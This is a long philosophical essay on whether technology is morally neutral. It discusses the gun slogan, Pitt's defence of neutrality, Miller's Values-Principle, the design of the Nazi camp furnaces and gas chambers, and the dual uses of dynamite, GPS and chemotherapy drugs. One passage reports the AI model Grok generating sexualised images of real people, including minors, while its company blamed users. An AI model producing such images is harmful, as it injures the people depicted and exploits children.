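# The "just a tool" argument: technologies made for mass harm, and general-purpose technologies such as computers and AI

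## What the "just a tool" argument says

The "just a tool" argument is a common defence of technologies that can do harm. Its proponents argue that a gun, a computer program or an AI model is neither good nor bad in itself, and that praise and blame belong to whoever uses it. The central claim is that technological artefacts cannot carry moral values, so only their uses can be good or bad. Philosophers call this the neutrality thesis. According to Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), most philosophers of technology reject it, but technology developers and the general public still repeat it. In *The dangerous myth of ‘neutral’ technology* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea "disturbingly resilient" after decades of research against it.

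Miller thinks the disagreement matters in practice, though it can seem to be only about words because both sides may condemn exactly the same acts. An engineer who regards a device as neutral may still refuse to build it because people will probably misuse it, but she has to weigh the good uses against the bad ones first. An engineer who thinks the device itself is evil can refuse without comparing its uses.

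### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* defines "technology" broadly, as all the means people make for practical ends, together with the ways of thinking that produce them. The neutrality debate is mostly about a narrower category, artefacts, which are things people make on purpose to serve an intended function, such as hammers, bridges and rifles. Sybren Heyndels's *Technology and Neutrality* (2023) sets aside borderline cases, such as a beaver's dam or a path that travellers create without meaning to, and the debate loses little without them.

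An artefact's function is what it is for, and its designers and users may see that differently. Its originally intended function is what its first designers meant it to do, while its use function is what users intend it to do. Heyndels quotes an example from the British mathematician Hannah Fry, who says that engineers invented GPS to launch nuclear missiles and that it now helps to deliver pizzas.

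A dual-use technology has both peaceful and seriously harmful uses. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, has many different uses across the economy, most of which its makers did not specify. Ammonium nitrate, which is used as a fertilizer and has also been used in bombs, is dual-use but not general-purpose. Ball dislikes the phrase "dual use" because it suggests that we can simply choose between good and bad, when many technologies (he mentions mobile phones) bring benefits and drawbacks together.

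### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Moral judgement applies to what people do with an object, that is, to its uses.
2. The object allows both good uses and bad uses.
3. So the object itself is morally neutral.
4. So the user alone is answerable for any harm.

Step 2 is a factual claim about which uses the object is fit for, how likely each use is and how much each one matters. The claim is plainly true of a hammer, but someone would have to check whether it is true of a nerve-gas shell. Finding one harmless use for the shell, such as holding a door open, wouldn't settle much, because almost any solid object can do that.

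The first two steps also fit together oddly. If moral judgement applied only to uses, an object with only bad uses would be as neutral as a hammer, and step 2 would be unnecessary. Anyone who relies on step 2 has already conceded that the uses an object allows bear on how we should judge it. The two steps are therefore separate arguments, one from the nature of moral judgement and one from the variety of uses. The difference is easy to miss with a hammer because both arguments lead to the same conclusion.

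Step 4 adds a claim about blame that does not follow from step 3. A kitchen knife is about as neutral as an artefact can be, but a shopkeeper who sells one to a man shouting that he will stab his neighbour shares the blame for the stabbing. Since a supplier can be to blame even when the object is neutral, the claim that neutrality excuses the makers of a technology needs its own argument.

### How people use it

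The stock illustration is a hammer, and the linguist Noam Chomsky gave a much-quoted version. In *The Purpose of Education*, a filmed interview presented at a London conference, Chomsky (2012) was discussing technology in schools when he called technology "basically neutral". He compared it to a hammer, which "doesn't care whether you use it to build a house" or whether a torturer uses it to crush a skull, and then extended the comparison to the internet. But he also warned that for people who explore the internet at random, without knowing what they are looking for, it is "a cult generator". That warning fits poorly with the hammer comparison because it describes what a technology tends to do in ordinary hands, and critics of neutrality point to such tendencies. Chomsky also stopped at step 3 of the argument and did not say who is responsible when someone uses a tool to do harm.

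In the American gun debate, the emphasis is on step 4. "Guns don't kill people, people do" became an unofficial slogan of the National Rifle Association in the late twentieth century, as the association changed from a body for hunters into a political lobby, according to New Global Politics' *Why Guns are More than Neutral Objects*. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* presents the slogan as one of two opposite philosophies of technology, in which guns are innocent means and the only important question is who is using them and for what. Taken literally, the slogan means only that a gun needs someone to fire it, which is true and undisputed. The listener has to add the claims that the gun is neutral and that the shooter alone is responsible.

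People now say much the same thing about AI. Frank Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, reports hearing it from prize-winning researchers in human-computer interaction, usually in the form "AI is just a tool - it matters how you use it." He replies by applying the sentence to cars. How people drive matters, but seat belts save lives however well people drive, and cars have reshaped American cities in ways that no single driver chose. This is an objection to step 1. Elavsky thinks people can reasonably judge how a technology is made and spread, and how it affects its surroundings, as well as what each user does with it.

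Some people who use the phrase are not making a moral argument. In January 2026, developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, were arguing over guidelines for code that contributors produce with software tools. Linus Torvalds (2026), who created Linux, wrote on the project's mailing list that he wanted the document to be a "just a tool" statement because he did not want it to side with either people who expect AI to bring disaster or people who expect it to revolutionise programming. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* reported that six months later, while defending a program that reviews proposed code, he wrote that "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use". He was arguing that the program is useful, and neither remark commits him to the neutrality thesis.

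The full argument, including the part about blame, came up in a dispute over Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, some of them minors, for users of Musk's social network X. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), where CSAM means child sexual abuse material, reported that X's safety team responded to the outcry with a warning to users. Anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. One X user compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." Musk replied to that post by repeating the warning. Ars Technica objected that Grok determines its own outputs. This is a fair objection to the analogy, because a pen adds nothing to what the writer had in mind.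 xAI later acted on step 4 by suing a user over such images, as The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM* reported.

### Strong and weak versions

"Technology is neutral" can mean several things, some much easier to refute than others. Heyndels formulates the strong neutrality thesis as the claim that technological artefacts cannot embody moral values. In this debate, an artefact embodies a value if it has that value because of how it was designed and what it does. A value is something people can endorse, such as fairness or safety. Fry states the neutrality claim in nearly the strongest possible terms, writing that "no object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself."

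One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every possible artefact. The critic can agree that hammers and most other things are neutral, and needs only a single artefact that carries a value. Heyndels points out that this artefact need not even exist, because a merely possible one would refute a claim of necessity. One candidate that Miller discusses is the sea dike, proposed by the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes. Cutting, the function of a knife, can serve all sorts of ends that have nothing to do with knives, but they think a sea dike's function of keeping the sea out can hardly be separated from the value of safety from flooding. Other critics use an example from the opposite extreme, the Nazi death camps.

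A counterexample of this kind does not refute the weaker versions. One is that most artefacts embody no values, which allows for exceptions such as a dike or a gas chamber. Another, which Heyndels considers, is that artefacts do embody values but the good and bad ones always cancel out. To refute this version, a critic has to show both that an artefact embodies some value and that nothing offsets it. Heyndels doubts that such a "calculus of values" makes sense at all, and it is hard to see what unit it would use.

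The weak versions are easier to defend but less useful for defending a particular device. Even if most artefacts are neutral, a given rifle or AI model might not be, and the only way to find out is to examine its design and uses. People who say "it's just a tool" to end a discussion therefore need the strong thesis, that all artefacts are neutral.

### Pitt's argument for the strong thesis

Explicit defences of the strong thesis are rare. The best known is by the American philosopher Joseph Pitt, who took the gun slogan as the title of a 2014 paper, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". In Heyndels's summary, Pitt's argument has two premises:

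- For an artefact to embody moral values, those values must be empirically identifiable in it.
- Moral values are not empirically identifiable in artefacts.

It follows that artefacts do not embody moral values. The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise.

Pitt applies the second premise to a famous example. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that Robert Moses, who planned the Long Island parkways outside New York, had deliberately made the overpasses too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport from reaching the beaches. Winner concluded that the bridges embodied Moses's racism. In a reply that Miller quotes at length, Pitt imagines the blueprint of an overpass and asks the critic to point to the value. She might point to the figure for the clearance, but the blueprint also gives many other figures, such as the depth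 of the roadbed, and Pitt asks why one of them is a human value while the others are only measurements. He raises the same objection about the finished bridge, asking "where are the values? I see bricks and stones and pavement, etc." He also asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

Scholars have disputed the historical accuracy of Winner's story since at least 1999, when Bernward Joerges, and separately Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, published criticisms of it. Miller assumes the story is true for the sake of argument. Heyndels notes that it is a problem for the strong thesis even if it is false, so long as somebody could have built such bridges for such a reason. Neither draws the further conclusion that the question looks empirical, since Winner and his critics argue from evidence about what the low clearance was for, even if nobody can settle it by examining the bridges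 alone. Pitt could reply that the evidence concerns Moses and not his bridges. Whether that reply works depends on what counts as being "in" an artefact, which is what most of the argument over Pitt is about.

Miller attacks both premises. He says Pitt's first premise confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. A blind woman may care deeply about excellence in archery and yet be unable to recognise an excellent archer. Heyndels is not convinced, and replies that the blind woman could learn a good deal from how the archer talks and how steadily he draws the bow. Heyndels adds that "identifiable" need not mean identifiable by everybody. A programmer could tell from X's code whether its algorithm boosts the owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program could not. Pitt never says who must be able to identify the value, so the first premise stays vague. Heyndels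 does not pursue this further and argues against the second premise instead.

The second premise gets part of its appeal from Pitt's definition of a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. Bridges can't endorse anything, so on this definition no bridge could have a value in it. Miller complains that Pitt comes close to assuming what he set out to prove. Heyndels makes the same complaint more precisely by distinguishing a value, such as fairness, from the act of endorsing it.

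Pitt also defends the second premise by arguing that people read the same object differently. In the football stadium at Virginia Tech, the university president sees prestige, the players see a step towards a professional career, and students see everything they love about the place. Pitt asks whose values the stadium embodies. Miller replies that a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people share certain beliefs about it, but it remains a five-dollar bill when one person disagrees. The comparison works well for flags and church crosses, which Miller also mentions, but he concedes that the stadium is less clear-cut.

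Heyndels's own objection is the most damaging. Pitt's questions about colour and weight assume that an artefact is only a physical object. That assumption would rule out functions as well as values, since nobody can point to a hammer's purpose on a blueprint or say how much that purpose weighs. Yet hammers plainly have a purpose. We call some hammers bad and say that a car has malfunctioned, and we couldn't learn from a list of masses and shapes that something had gone wrong. Engineers describe artefacts by their functions all the time. If people can find out what an artefact is for, the fact that values have no colour is no reason to think people can't find them too. Heyndels admits that this doesn't conclusively refute a philosopher who thinks physics can in principle describe everything, but that philosopher still has to explain what a malfunction is.

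Pitt's view still has some support. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, side with a later restatement of it against the philosopher David Morrow. Morrow argues that technologies make some actions easier and others harder, and so lead people towards good or bad results they never intended. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi accept that design influences behaviour but deny that this means the artefact contains a value. They are right that showing an influence on behaviour is not enough to show that an artefact contains a value.

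Pitt also argues that if artefacts do embody values, they do so only in a trivial sense. An engineer choosing between an established way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper new one must decide how sure to be that the new one is safe. That decision weighs money against lives, and the ceiling reflects it. But every human decision involves weighing of this kind, so Pitt thinks this isn't special to technology. Miller replies that artefacts last. If Winner's history is right, the overpasses kept buses off the parkways long after segregation had lost its legal and political support. Customs can also be hard to change, as Miller acknowledges, but changing a large structure brings physical difficulties. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to people with disabilities, but to do so now, engineers would have to dig up much of it and move the water pipes and power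 lines around it.

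## Can a device made only for killing be neutral?

A single artefact that carries a moral value would refute the strong neutrality thesis, and critics usually cite the Nazi death camp. In *On the neutrality of technology*, the philosopher Eric Katz (2005) wrote that "the evil of the death camps was designed into the technological artifacts themselves" (quoted in Miller). He rejected the idea that the camps were ordinary buildings and machines that the SS happened to use for murder.

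Katz was writing about both the organisation and the equipment of the camps, but only the equipment tests the neutrality thesis, since nobody doubts that an organisation can have evil aims. A defender of neutrality could say that the evil lay entirely in the guards, orders and timetables, and not in the ovens. Miller anticipates this reply and says that he and Katz are defending the harder claim that the bricks and iron parts can embody values too.

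### How the camp equipment differed

Miller summarises the physical evidence. The camp furnaces had more muffles (the chambers in which bodies burn) than ordinary cremation furnaces, so that they could burn bodies faster. They had no ornament. They mixed the ashes of different people, because no grieving family would be there to bury the remains. The designers of the gas chambers aimed for efficient killing and secrecy.

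J. A. Topf & Sons of Erfurt, which mainly made brewery equipment, built furnaces for both town crematoria and the Nazi camps. *A Perfectly Normal Company*, published by the Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance, reproduces the strict rules the firm had to follow in the towns. German regulations of the 1930s allowed only one body in a chamber at a time. Operators had to attach a numbered, heatproof plaque to each coffin and later seal it up with that person's ashes, and they were not allowed to speed up the burning. Kurt Prüfer, the firm's crematorium engineer, had insisted that cremation must not "sink to the same level as carcass incineration".

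Prüfer then designed ovens for the SS that burned several bodies at a time, without coffins, and nobody could separate the ashes, according to Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance's *Accessories and Accomplices within the Company*. Buchenwald Memorial's *Crematorium* traces the design to rubbish incinerators. Karen Bartlett, who wrote a book about the firm, writes in *Time* that civilian ovens burned bodies only in super-heated air, while the camp ovens burned them directly in the flames. On a 1939 drawing for Buchenwald, Prüfer wrote "incineration chamber" instead of "cremation chamber". Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance's *Topf & Sons as Partners of the SS* records that the firm's engineers also offered designs that exceeded what the SS had asked for. In October 1942 the firm applied to patent a "continuous operation corpse incineration furnace for intensive use" (translation from the website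 PHDN).

Some of Topf's equipment supports the view that tools are neutral. The firm supplied the camps with the same kind of plaques and ash containers that town crematoria used. At Buchenwald, families of some of the dead could pay for an urn, which the staff filled with ashes at random and labelled with a plaque. Town crematoria used these objects to identify the dead, while the camp staff used them to deceive relatives, without any change in their construction. The ovens don't support the neutrality view in the same way, because Prüfer had to change their construction to suit the new customer.

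Even so, a cremation furnace doesn't kill anyone. The Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance reports that Prüfer designed the three-muffle oven for Auschwitz-Birkenau when the SS still planned to build a prisoner-of-war camp there, and that the camp became a place of extermination during construction. A defender could also say that a furnace able to burn many bodies quickly would be useful in an epidemic. Fritz Sander, Prüfer's superior and the inventor named in the patent application, recommended his own oven to his employers as a way of "restoring hygiene" in wartime.

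The gas chamber is a better counterexample than the furnace because it is much harder to redescribe in this way. An essay in The New Atlantis mentions the fake shower fittings that deceived the victims and the roof openings through which the killers dropped cyanide pellets. Topf supplied the ventilation for the chambers, and Prüfer suggested warming them with waste heat from the ovens so that the poison, Zyklon B, would evaporate.

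Katz also claims more broadly that the camps' technology expressed a specifically Nazi view of the world. *From Combine to Concentration Camp*, an undergraduate thesis (Liebmann, 2009), disputes this. The chemical company IG Farben ran its own camp at Monowitz, near Auschwitz, and copied the SS's brutal discipline and its selection of weak prisoners for death. Liebmann argues that it did so to produce rubber and protect its investment, and that ideology had little to do with it. If that is right, Katz may have misidentified some of the values at work. That wouldn't make the gas chambers neutral, though, and working prisoners to death for profit isn't a neutral aim either.

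### Miller's principle

A list of sinister features doesn't explain why those features should count as embodying anything. Miller supplies a general rule, which he calls the Values-Principle. An artefact embodies a value, good or bad, if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a function that is value-laden, as protecting people from floods is.
2. It needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively.
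3. Nothing else reasonably justifies its having those features.

Meeting all three conditions is enough for an artefact to embody a value, but Miller does not think it is the only way. He discusses a Hewlett-Packard camera that tracked a white woman's face but failed to track a black man's. He thinks the failure may reveal its makers' unspoken assumptions about who their customers were, even though the camera doesn't meet all three conditions.

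Whether the death-camp furnace counts as value-laden depends on how its function is described. "Disposing quickly and untraceably of people the SS has murdered" is plainly a value-laden function, and the extra muffles and mixed ashes served it. "Burning many bodies quickly" is less plainly value-laden, and an epidemic might justify the same features. Miller's third condition doesn't settle which description to use, because "justification" could mean the designers' actual reason or any good reason somebody might have. If the actual reason counts, an imaginary epidemic is irrelevant. If any good reason will do, the furnace may not count as value-laden, though it is still hard to think of a decent purpose for a gas chamber with dummy showers.

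A nuclear warhead's function is to release enough energy at once to destroy a city or a military target, which requires a device built to explode. Generating electricity does not justify that device, because a power station needs a slow, controlled reaction. Deterrence is the best candidate for another justification, but a warhead deters an enemy only because it could destroy the enemy's cities. Deterrence could therefore be a separate justification or the same destructive function used for a different end. Until that is decided, it is uncertain whether the warhead meets the third condition.

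The principle gives us no reason to say that a kitchen knife embodies violence. Cutting is not value-laden in itself, and anyone slicing an onion needs the sharp edge, just as a murderer does.

The third condition lets us investigate the vague complaint that a device has "few other uses". We take each feature in turn and ask what else it would be good for. A harmless use counts only if it depends on the feature, as the knife's harmless uses depend on its edge. Propping a door open with a nerve-gas shell doesn't count, and adding more uses of that kind makes no difference.

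The answer can depend on facts that are hard to get. If low overpasses on Long Island were cheaper, their height had another justification, and they would not count as racist under the principle. Miller has the same difficulty with the iPhone XS, which reportedly used a custom processor to smooth wrinkles in selfies. He says the processor would embody social and aesthetic values if parts of it were useful for nothing else, but Apple does not disclose enough for outsiders to know. He also leaves "reasonable" undefined, so people who disagree about what is worth doing will sometimes disagree about the answer.

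### The reply that there is only brick and iron

Pitt would probably say of a gas chamber, as he said of the Long Island bridges, that we can see the materials but no evil. In this case the materials are brick, pipes and holes in the roof. He could still accept that the designers were evil. As Costa and Andrade (2024) explain in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, he holds that intentions are states of the designer's mind, not of the thing built.

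Costa and Andrade call Pitt's second argument the "too many values" argument. Every artefact results from many decisions by many people, each with their own values, so picking out one value as the artefact's is arbitrary. Pitt's example is the F-16 fighter jet, which some people admire for its speed or handling and others hate because it is for fighting wars.

The history of the camp ovens fits this argument uncomfortably well. Time reports that Prüfer demanded a bonus for design work he had done in his free time, and that Sander designed his rival oven because the two men were feuding. The firm never earned more than 3% of its income from the SS. Greed, vanity and office politics shaped the ovens along with the SS's aims, so Pitt could ask whose values they embodied.

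Miller's principle offers a way to choose, because it depends on what the features are for, not on why each contributor took part. Prüfer's wish for a bonus would explain his enthusiasm just as well if he had been designing malting equipment, but it can't explain why an oven had three muffles. Similarly, many people love the F-16's handling, but its designers gave it that handling so that it could fight.

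Miller's more direct answer to Pitt is less successful. He argues that people can sometimes read values directly from an object or its paperwork. The design documents for a computer game that taught girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity as guiding values, and a "danger" sign conveys the value of safety. One objection is that the value lies in the sign's message, not in the sign. Miller replies that a message needs some material to carry it, and that the material must be suitable. For example, a sign that flashes so brightly that it distracts drivers doesn't embody safety.

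Heyndels finds this inadequate. A defender of neutrality can agree that every message needs a suitable material and still insist that the material itself is neutral and carries the message only because people interpret it that way. He seems to be right. An internal Topf memorandum referred to a "gas cellar" at Auschwitz, and the names and initials on it show which managers had seen it. This is strong evidence of what the managers knew, but it doesn't by itself show that the meaning was in the building rather than in how people interpreted it.

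Heyndels's own answer is that nobody can describe an object as an artefact without mentioning its function. He takes from the philosophers Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers the idea that artefacts have a "dual nature", meaning that each is a physical structure with a function that we can't explain without mentioning human purposes. Pitt's inventory of brick and iron is accurate, but it describes building materials. To describe a gas chamber, he has to say what the room was for.

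At Auschwitz, the forced-draught equipment on Topf's ovens kept overheating under the heavy loads until the operators had to dismantle it. Even with a complete record of temperatures, we could not know that this was a failure unless we also knew what the equipment was supposed to do. In the basement of one crematorium, the SS gave the undressing room the cover name "morgue", but Heinrich Messing, the Topf fitter who installed the ventilation in March 1943, called it the "undressing room" in his service report. The cover name was a lie only because the room had a real purpose, which the SS were concealing.

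Heyndels adds that people find out such facts by respectable methods. Biologists establish that the heart is for pumping blood, and historians use records and testimony to establish what a building was for, as they have tried to do with Moses's bridges. They can be wrong, as any empirical researcher can. He then connects functions to values through intentions, which everyone agrees can be judged morally. He thinks we have enough evidence to say that an artefact embodies evil if its designers meant it to do something evil and its users mostly did that with it, as was the case with the gas chambers.

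Pitt has most room to resist this last move. He could accept that the chamber had a function but deny that the evil of the function belongs to the chamber. Working well is different from being good. Katz (2011) observes in *The Nazi Engineers* that the people who designed the camps were, technically speaking, "good engineers", and in that sense they built good gas chambers. But an artefact's function also comes from human intentions, and we still say that the function belongs to the artefact. Pitt therefore needs to explain why depending on intentions prevents values, but not functions, from belonging to it. He might say that we need functions to explain why the chamber has the parts it has, whereas calling it evil explains nothing further. That position is possible, but it claims much less than saying there is only brick to be seen. It also no longer depends on whether anyone can find the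 value, because anyone who establishes that the room was for murdering people has found everything the critic was pointing to.

### Is predictable misuse enough?

One possible compromise in the debate over where values are located is that gas chambers are neutral, like everything else, but engineers should refuse to build them because they can predict that the users will commit murder.

Miller rejects the compromise because it still leaves the engineer weighing good uses against bad. He argues that if death camps are neutral, they must have some good uses, and that someone can always think of a benefit. Slavery produced economic growth and lower prices, but we condemn it without weighing those benefits against the harm, and he thinks we should treat death camps the same way.

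This reply has problems. Under the strong thesis, even an object with only bad uses is neutral, so the thesis doesn't imply that death camps have good uses. Nor does it commit anyone to weighing harms against benefits. A person can believe that murder is wrong whatever its benefits, and that helping a murderer is wrong too. She could then refuse to build a gas chamber without weighing anything, and still regard the finished room as neutral. The comparison with slavery doesn't help, because slavery is a practice rather than an object, and the neutrality thesis has always allowed people to condemn practices outright.

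Miller also tries to separate the two views with an imagined emergency in which most of the population has turned into flesh-eating zombies and the survivors are considering death camps with gas chambers and furnaces. He pairs this with the plot of *Torchwood: Miracle Day*, a 2011 television series in which people stop dying. Officials who had secretly planned for this have built furnaces to burn those they think no longer deserve to live, such as the very ill and the very old. Miller says that if the neutrality thesis is true, building such furnaces in preparation is permissible, since only their use can be good or bad. If the thesis is false, and Katz is right about the camps, the furnaces are inherently evil and nobody should build them even in desperate conditions.

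The *Torchwood* case doesn't show this. Burning sick people alive is murder, and someone who thinks furnaces are neutral can still object to building one for that purpose. Preparing for a murder is an act, so people who hold either view can judge it morally.

The zombie case causes trouble for Miller's own principle. Suppose the zombies are no longer people and will kill everyone else unless the survivors kill them first. Then the survivors have a reasonable justification for the chamber's features, or at least think they do, and we would have to argue with them about it. The third condition is now in doubt, and without it we cannot use the principle to judge the chamber. Miller also says in the same article that the values in an artefact depend on a context of use. On his account, a gun drifting in outer space is neutral, and if it reaches aliens whom it cannot harm, it does not embody the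 same values for them as it does for us. If context matters that much for a gun, it is hard to see how a gas chamber could be evil in every context, including one that nobody has yet encountered.

Even if a gas chamber for zombies embodied evil, it wouldn't follow that the survivors must never build one. If an object embodies something bad, that is a reason not to make it, but people sometimes have stronger reasons to make it. To reach an absolute ban, Miller also has to assume that no emergency could outweigh this kind of evil, and he doesn't argue for that assumption.

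He does remark that the Nazis described Jews as sub-human, much as the survivors describe the zombies, and this could support a firm rule. People who believe they face an emergency that justifies mass killing have often been deceived, or are deceiving others, so we should distrust that belief. This is a powerful reason not to build death camps, but it depends on how people are likely to misjudge and misuse them, so it supports the compromise he was trying to refute.

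The emergency therefore does not show that the neutrality thesis permits what its opponents forbid. The two views still differ, though less than Miller suggests. If a government wanted a working gas chamber and could somehow guarantee that nobody would ever use it, someone who objects only to predictable misuse would no longer have an objection. Someone who thinks the chamber embodies evil would still have one, though it might be outweighed if enough depended on building the chamber. In practice no government could give such a guarantee, so the two will nearly always agree about gas chambers. They are more likely to disagree about devices whose misuse is uncertain, because there the compromise requires an estimate of how likely the misuse is.

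### How far the counterexample reaches

None of this is enough to defend the strong thesis. A gas chamber embodies a moral value in the same way it has a function, through what its makers meant it to do and how they built it to do that. Someone can still hold the thesis by denying that artefacts really have functions, or by finding a reason to treat values differently from functions.

The camps don't show that all technology is value-laden, though Katz sometimes seems to think they do. In his 2011 article, he asks how an engineer can know that the values he embodies in his products are good, which suggests that every product embodies values. That may be true, but the argument for it would have to come from ordinary products, and most of them would fail Miller's principle, as the kitchen knife does. The gas chamber is also an unusually easy case because its designers and users wanted the same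 thing. It therefore doesn't help us decide whose purpose counts when people use a device for something its designers never had in mind.

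## What design history shows, and where it misleads

A chair used for years as a doorstop is still a chair. The usual explanation is that someone made it for sitting on, and that what an artefact is depends on what its maker was trying to make. In the philosopher Risto Hilpinen's version of this idea, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an artefact's existence and some of its properties depend on its author's intention to make an object of a certain kind. On this view, a fallen log as comfortable as a bench is still not a bench, because nobody made it to be one. The maker's purpose would also explain how an artefact can malfunction.

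Hilpinen's condition covers only some of an artefact's properties. According to the same entry, an artefact's actual character is always much richer than its author intended. Someone who makes a chair intends a seat, but the chair can also burn, wedge a door shut or break a window. So the maker's purpose could determine what kind of thing an object is without determining whether it is morally good or bad.

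### Designing for a value

Van de Poel and Kroes, in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), try to connect the two. On their account, an artefact embodies a value if it meets two conditions:

1. Its designed properties have the potential to achieve or contribute to that value in appropriate circumstances.
2. They have that potential because the designers designed the artefact for that value.

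A technology embodies a value only if it was designed to serve that value and is able to do so. A pacemaker built so badly that it is more likely to kill its wearer than save him doesn't embody the value of saving lives, whatever its designers intended. A hygrometer, which measures humidity, may help a museum protect its paintings, but it doesn't embody the value of protecting them because that isn't its function. The same conditions apply to evil. If the Nazi gas chambers had been unable to kill, we might condemn the designers' intentions but not the chambers. Because the chambers could kill as intended, we have reason to abhor them as well as the people who planned them.

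Van de Poel and Kroes also separate the value an artefact embodies from the value people realise by using it. A speed bump embodies traffic safety because its designers shaped it to slow drivers down. On a racing circuit, where drivers take it as fast as they can, it may do nothing for safety, but it still has the potential its designers gave it. They suggest identifying the embodied value by asking what happens when people use the artefact properly, as its designers envisaged. They acknowledge that a designer could describe a "proper use" so eccentric that nobody will ever follow it.

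In a footnote they call the two conditions sufficient and leave open whether these are also necessary, which is the important question for design history. If the conditions are only sufficient, an artefact might come to embody a value in some other way, such as through years of use. If they are necessary, an artefact embodies a value only if its designers meant it to, so a device designed without evil intent cannot embody evil, whatever people later do with it. Critics have attacked this stronger reading.

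### Klenk's alternative

The philosopher Michael Klenk, one of those critics, objects that the strong reading fixes an artefact's value when its designers finish with it, although people constantly put old things to new purposes. Members of a design team may also want different things, and it is unclear whose intention should count. Intentions are hard to discover afterwards, too. A designer may have chosen a wooden part because wood was cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and the part looks the same in each case. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, shares Klenk's doubts about accounts that rest on designed properties.

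Klenk replaces the designer's intention with affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what a thing offers those who encounter it. A flat surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler. On Klenk's account, an artefact embodies a value if it gives some group of people, in some conditions, an ability that we have reason to welcome or oppose. An AK-47 makes killing easy, and we have reason to oppose that, so the rifle is morally bad. This judgment doesn't depend on Mikhail Kalashnikov's intention, which may have been to defend his country.

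An affordance in this sense doesn't depend on how the owner feels about the object. Miller and Geoffrey Canada were both able to shoot someone with the guns they carried, but they felt differently about carrying them. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager "had been like becoming a superhero".

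Objects have too many affordances. Given enough time, one person can kill another even with a spoon. Klenk replies that we should ask how many people would have the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. This deals with the spoon but not with the bread knife, because plenty of people could stab someone in a normal kitchen. The knife seems harmless because people so rarely try to stab anyone with it, and Klenk's questions don't cover how often people try. Van de Poel and Kroes can set the stabbing aside because nobody designed the knife for it, but Klenk needs another reason.

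### Heyndels's four kinds of function

Heyndels gives both designers and users a place. He sorts functions by two questions. Does the function help to explain why the artefact exists, or does it only contribute to what some larger system can do? And did anybody intend it? Philosophers call a function of the first sort "aetiological", from the Greek for "cause", and one of the second sort a "system function". The two questions give four kinds, with these examples:

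| | Somebody intends it | Nobody intends it |
|---|---|---|
| It explains why the artefact exists | A sea dike protects people from floods | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity |
| It contributes to a larger system | A dike works with canals and pumping stations to control water | Phones and cars designed around men help to keep women at a disadvantage |

The dike appears twice because one function can be of both kinds. Sociologists might discover that a totem pole holds a tribe together, though the tribe may never have noticed. If such poles didn't do this, people might have stopped making them, so the function helps to explain why they exist even though no carver had it in mind.

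An intended function can help explain an artefact's existence in two ways. The originally intended function explains why somebody first made it, while the use function may explain why people still make it, as when a factory keeps producing something for customers who use it in ways the inventor did not expect. Heyndels uses this difference to answer Klenk. If designers made a thing for a bad purpose and most of its later uses are good, it plausibly now embodies a different value. Intentions still matter, but not only those of the first designers.

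That seems right, though a use can be common or terrible without being what keeps an artefact in production. Murderers use kitchen knives, for example, but cutlery firms don't depend on selling to them. So we have to check each artefact's history to find out which uses have kept it in production.

### When origin and use diverge

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. Miners and builders were already blasting with nitroglycerine, a liquid that a jolt could set off, and in 1864 an explosion at the family's works had killed his younger brother. Nobel found that soaking the liquid into a porous earth made it much safer to handle. He intended dynamite for mines, quarries and tunnels, but armies soon used it to blow up bridges, and by the 1880s political bombers were using it too. Heyndels suggests that killing is a use function of dynamite in so far as it helps explain why people have kept making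 it. Killing probably explains little of this, because dynamite was too sensitive for ordinary artillery shells, and demand from mines and quarries kept the factories in business. Nobel's peaceful purpose for dynamite did not extend to all his inventions. In 1887 he patented ballistite, a smokeless propellant for guns.

The Department of Defense began GPS in 1973 for military navigation in general, which included guiding weapons but also locating ships, aircraft and soldiers. It is therefore too simple to treat GPS as the opposite case, a weapon turned into a convenience, or to say, as Hannah Fry does, that engineers invented it to launch nuclear missiles. An earlier American system, Transit, did give submarines carrying nuclear missiles their positions. For years the department deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, until President Clinton ended the practice in 2000. That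 change is better evidence of the government's commitment to civilian users than anything in the 1973 plans.

The American armed forces still run the satellites, though, and still use them to guide weapons. The pizza courier relies on those satellites through a receiver in a phone, whose designers were not thinking about missiles. Fry compares the origin of the satellites with the use of the phone, but the satellites and the phone are different artefacts with different histories.

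The nitrogen mustards raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They are chemical relatives of the mustard gas of the First World War, and several governments developed them as weapons. In 1942 researchers at Yale University, under a secret government contract, gave one to a man with advanced lymphoma because they knew such compounds destroy white blood cells. His tumours shrank for a while, then returned, and he died. Another nitrogen mustard, mechlorethamine, still became one of the first chemotherapy drugs. By contrast, chemists first designed a close relative, HN-1, to remove warts, and it only later became a candidate weapon.

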